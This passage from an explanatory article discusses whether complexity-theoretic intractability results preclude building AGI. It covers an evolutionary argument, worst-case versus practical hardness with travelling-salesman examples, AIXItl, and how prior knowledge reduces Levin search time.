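Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings that use language. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. *Computation complexity of AGI design* accepts that the unlikely event happened, since, as Shulman and Bostrom noted, people could only find themselves where it did. Guerzhoy considers it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, but rejecting the claim of intractability is easier than accepting either conclusion. His argument is also about producing intelligence by any route, while the theorem covers only learning it from examples of behaviour.

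### Short, affordable and sufficient

As with P versus NP, even a correct proof of intractability would apply only to the worst case, which people rarely need to solve. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways around such proofs, including accepting approximate answers. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a classic hard problem, but programs have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

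Language models provide more evidence of this kind. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP without breaking encryption.

A shortcut would have to be short, run with a practical amount of computation, and work well enough in our world. AIXItl is short but needs too much computation. The brain learns with a practical amount, though its method may not be short. Theorists haven't proved that a method with all three properties exists, or that it can't.

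Knowledge about the world can replace an enormous amount of computation. Each correct bit of information about the target program halves the time Levin search needs. If the program has 100 bits and 60 are already known, about a trillion candidates remain, and a computer that tests a billion a second would get through them in 18 minutes. No known theorem establishes how much knowledge a learner needs in advance to cope with our world, or whether that knowledge would fit on a few pages.
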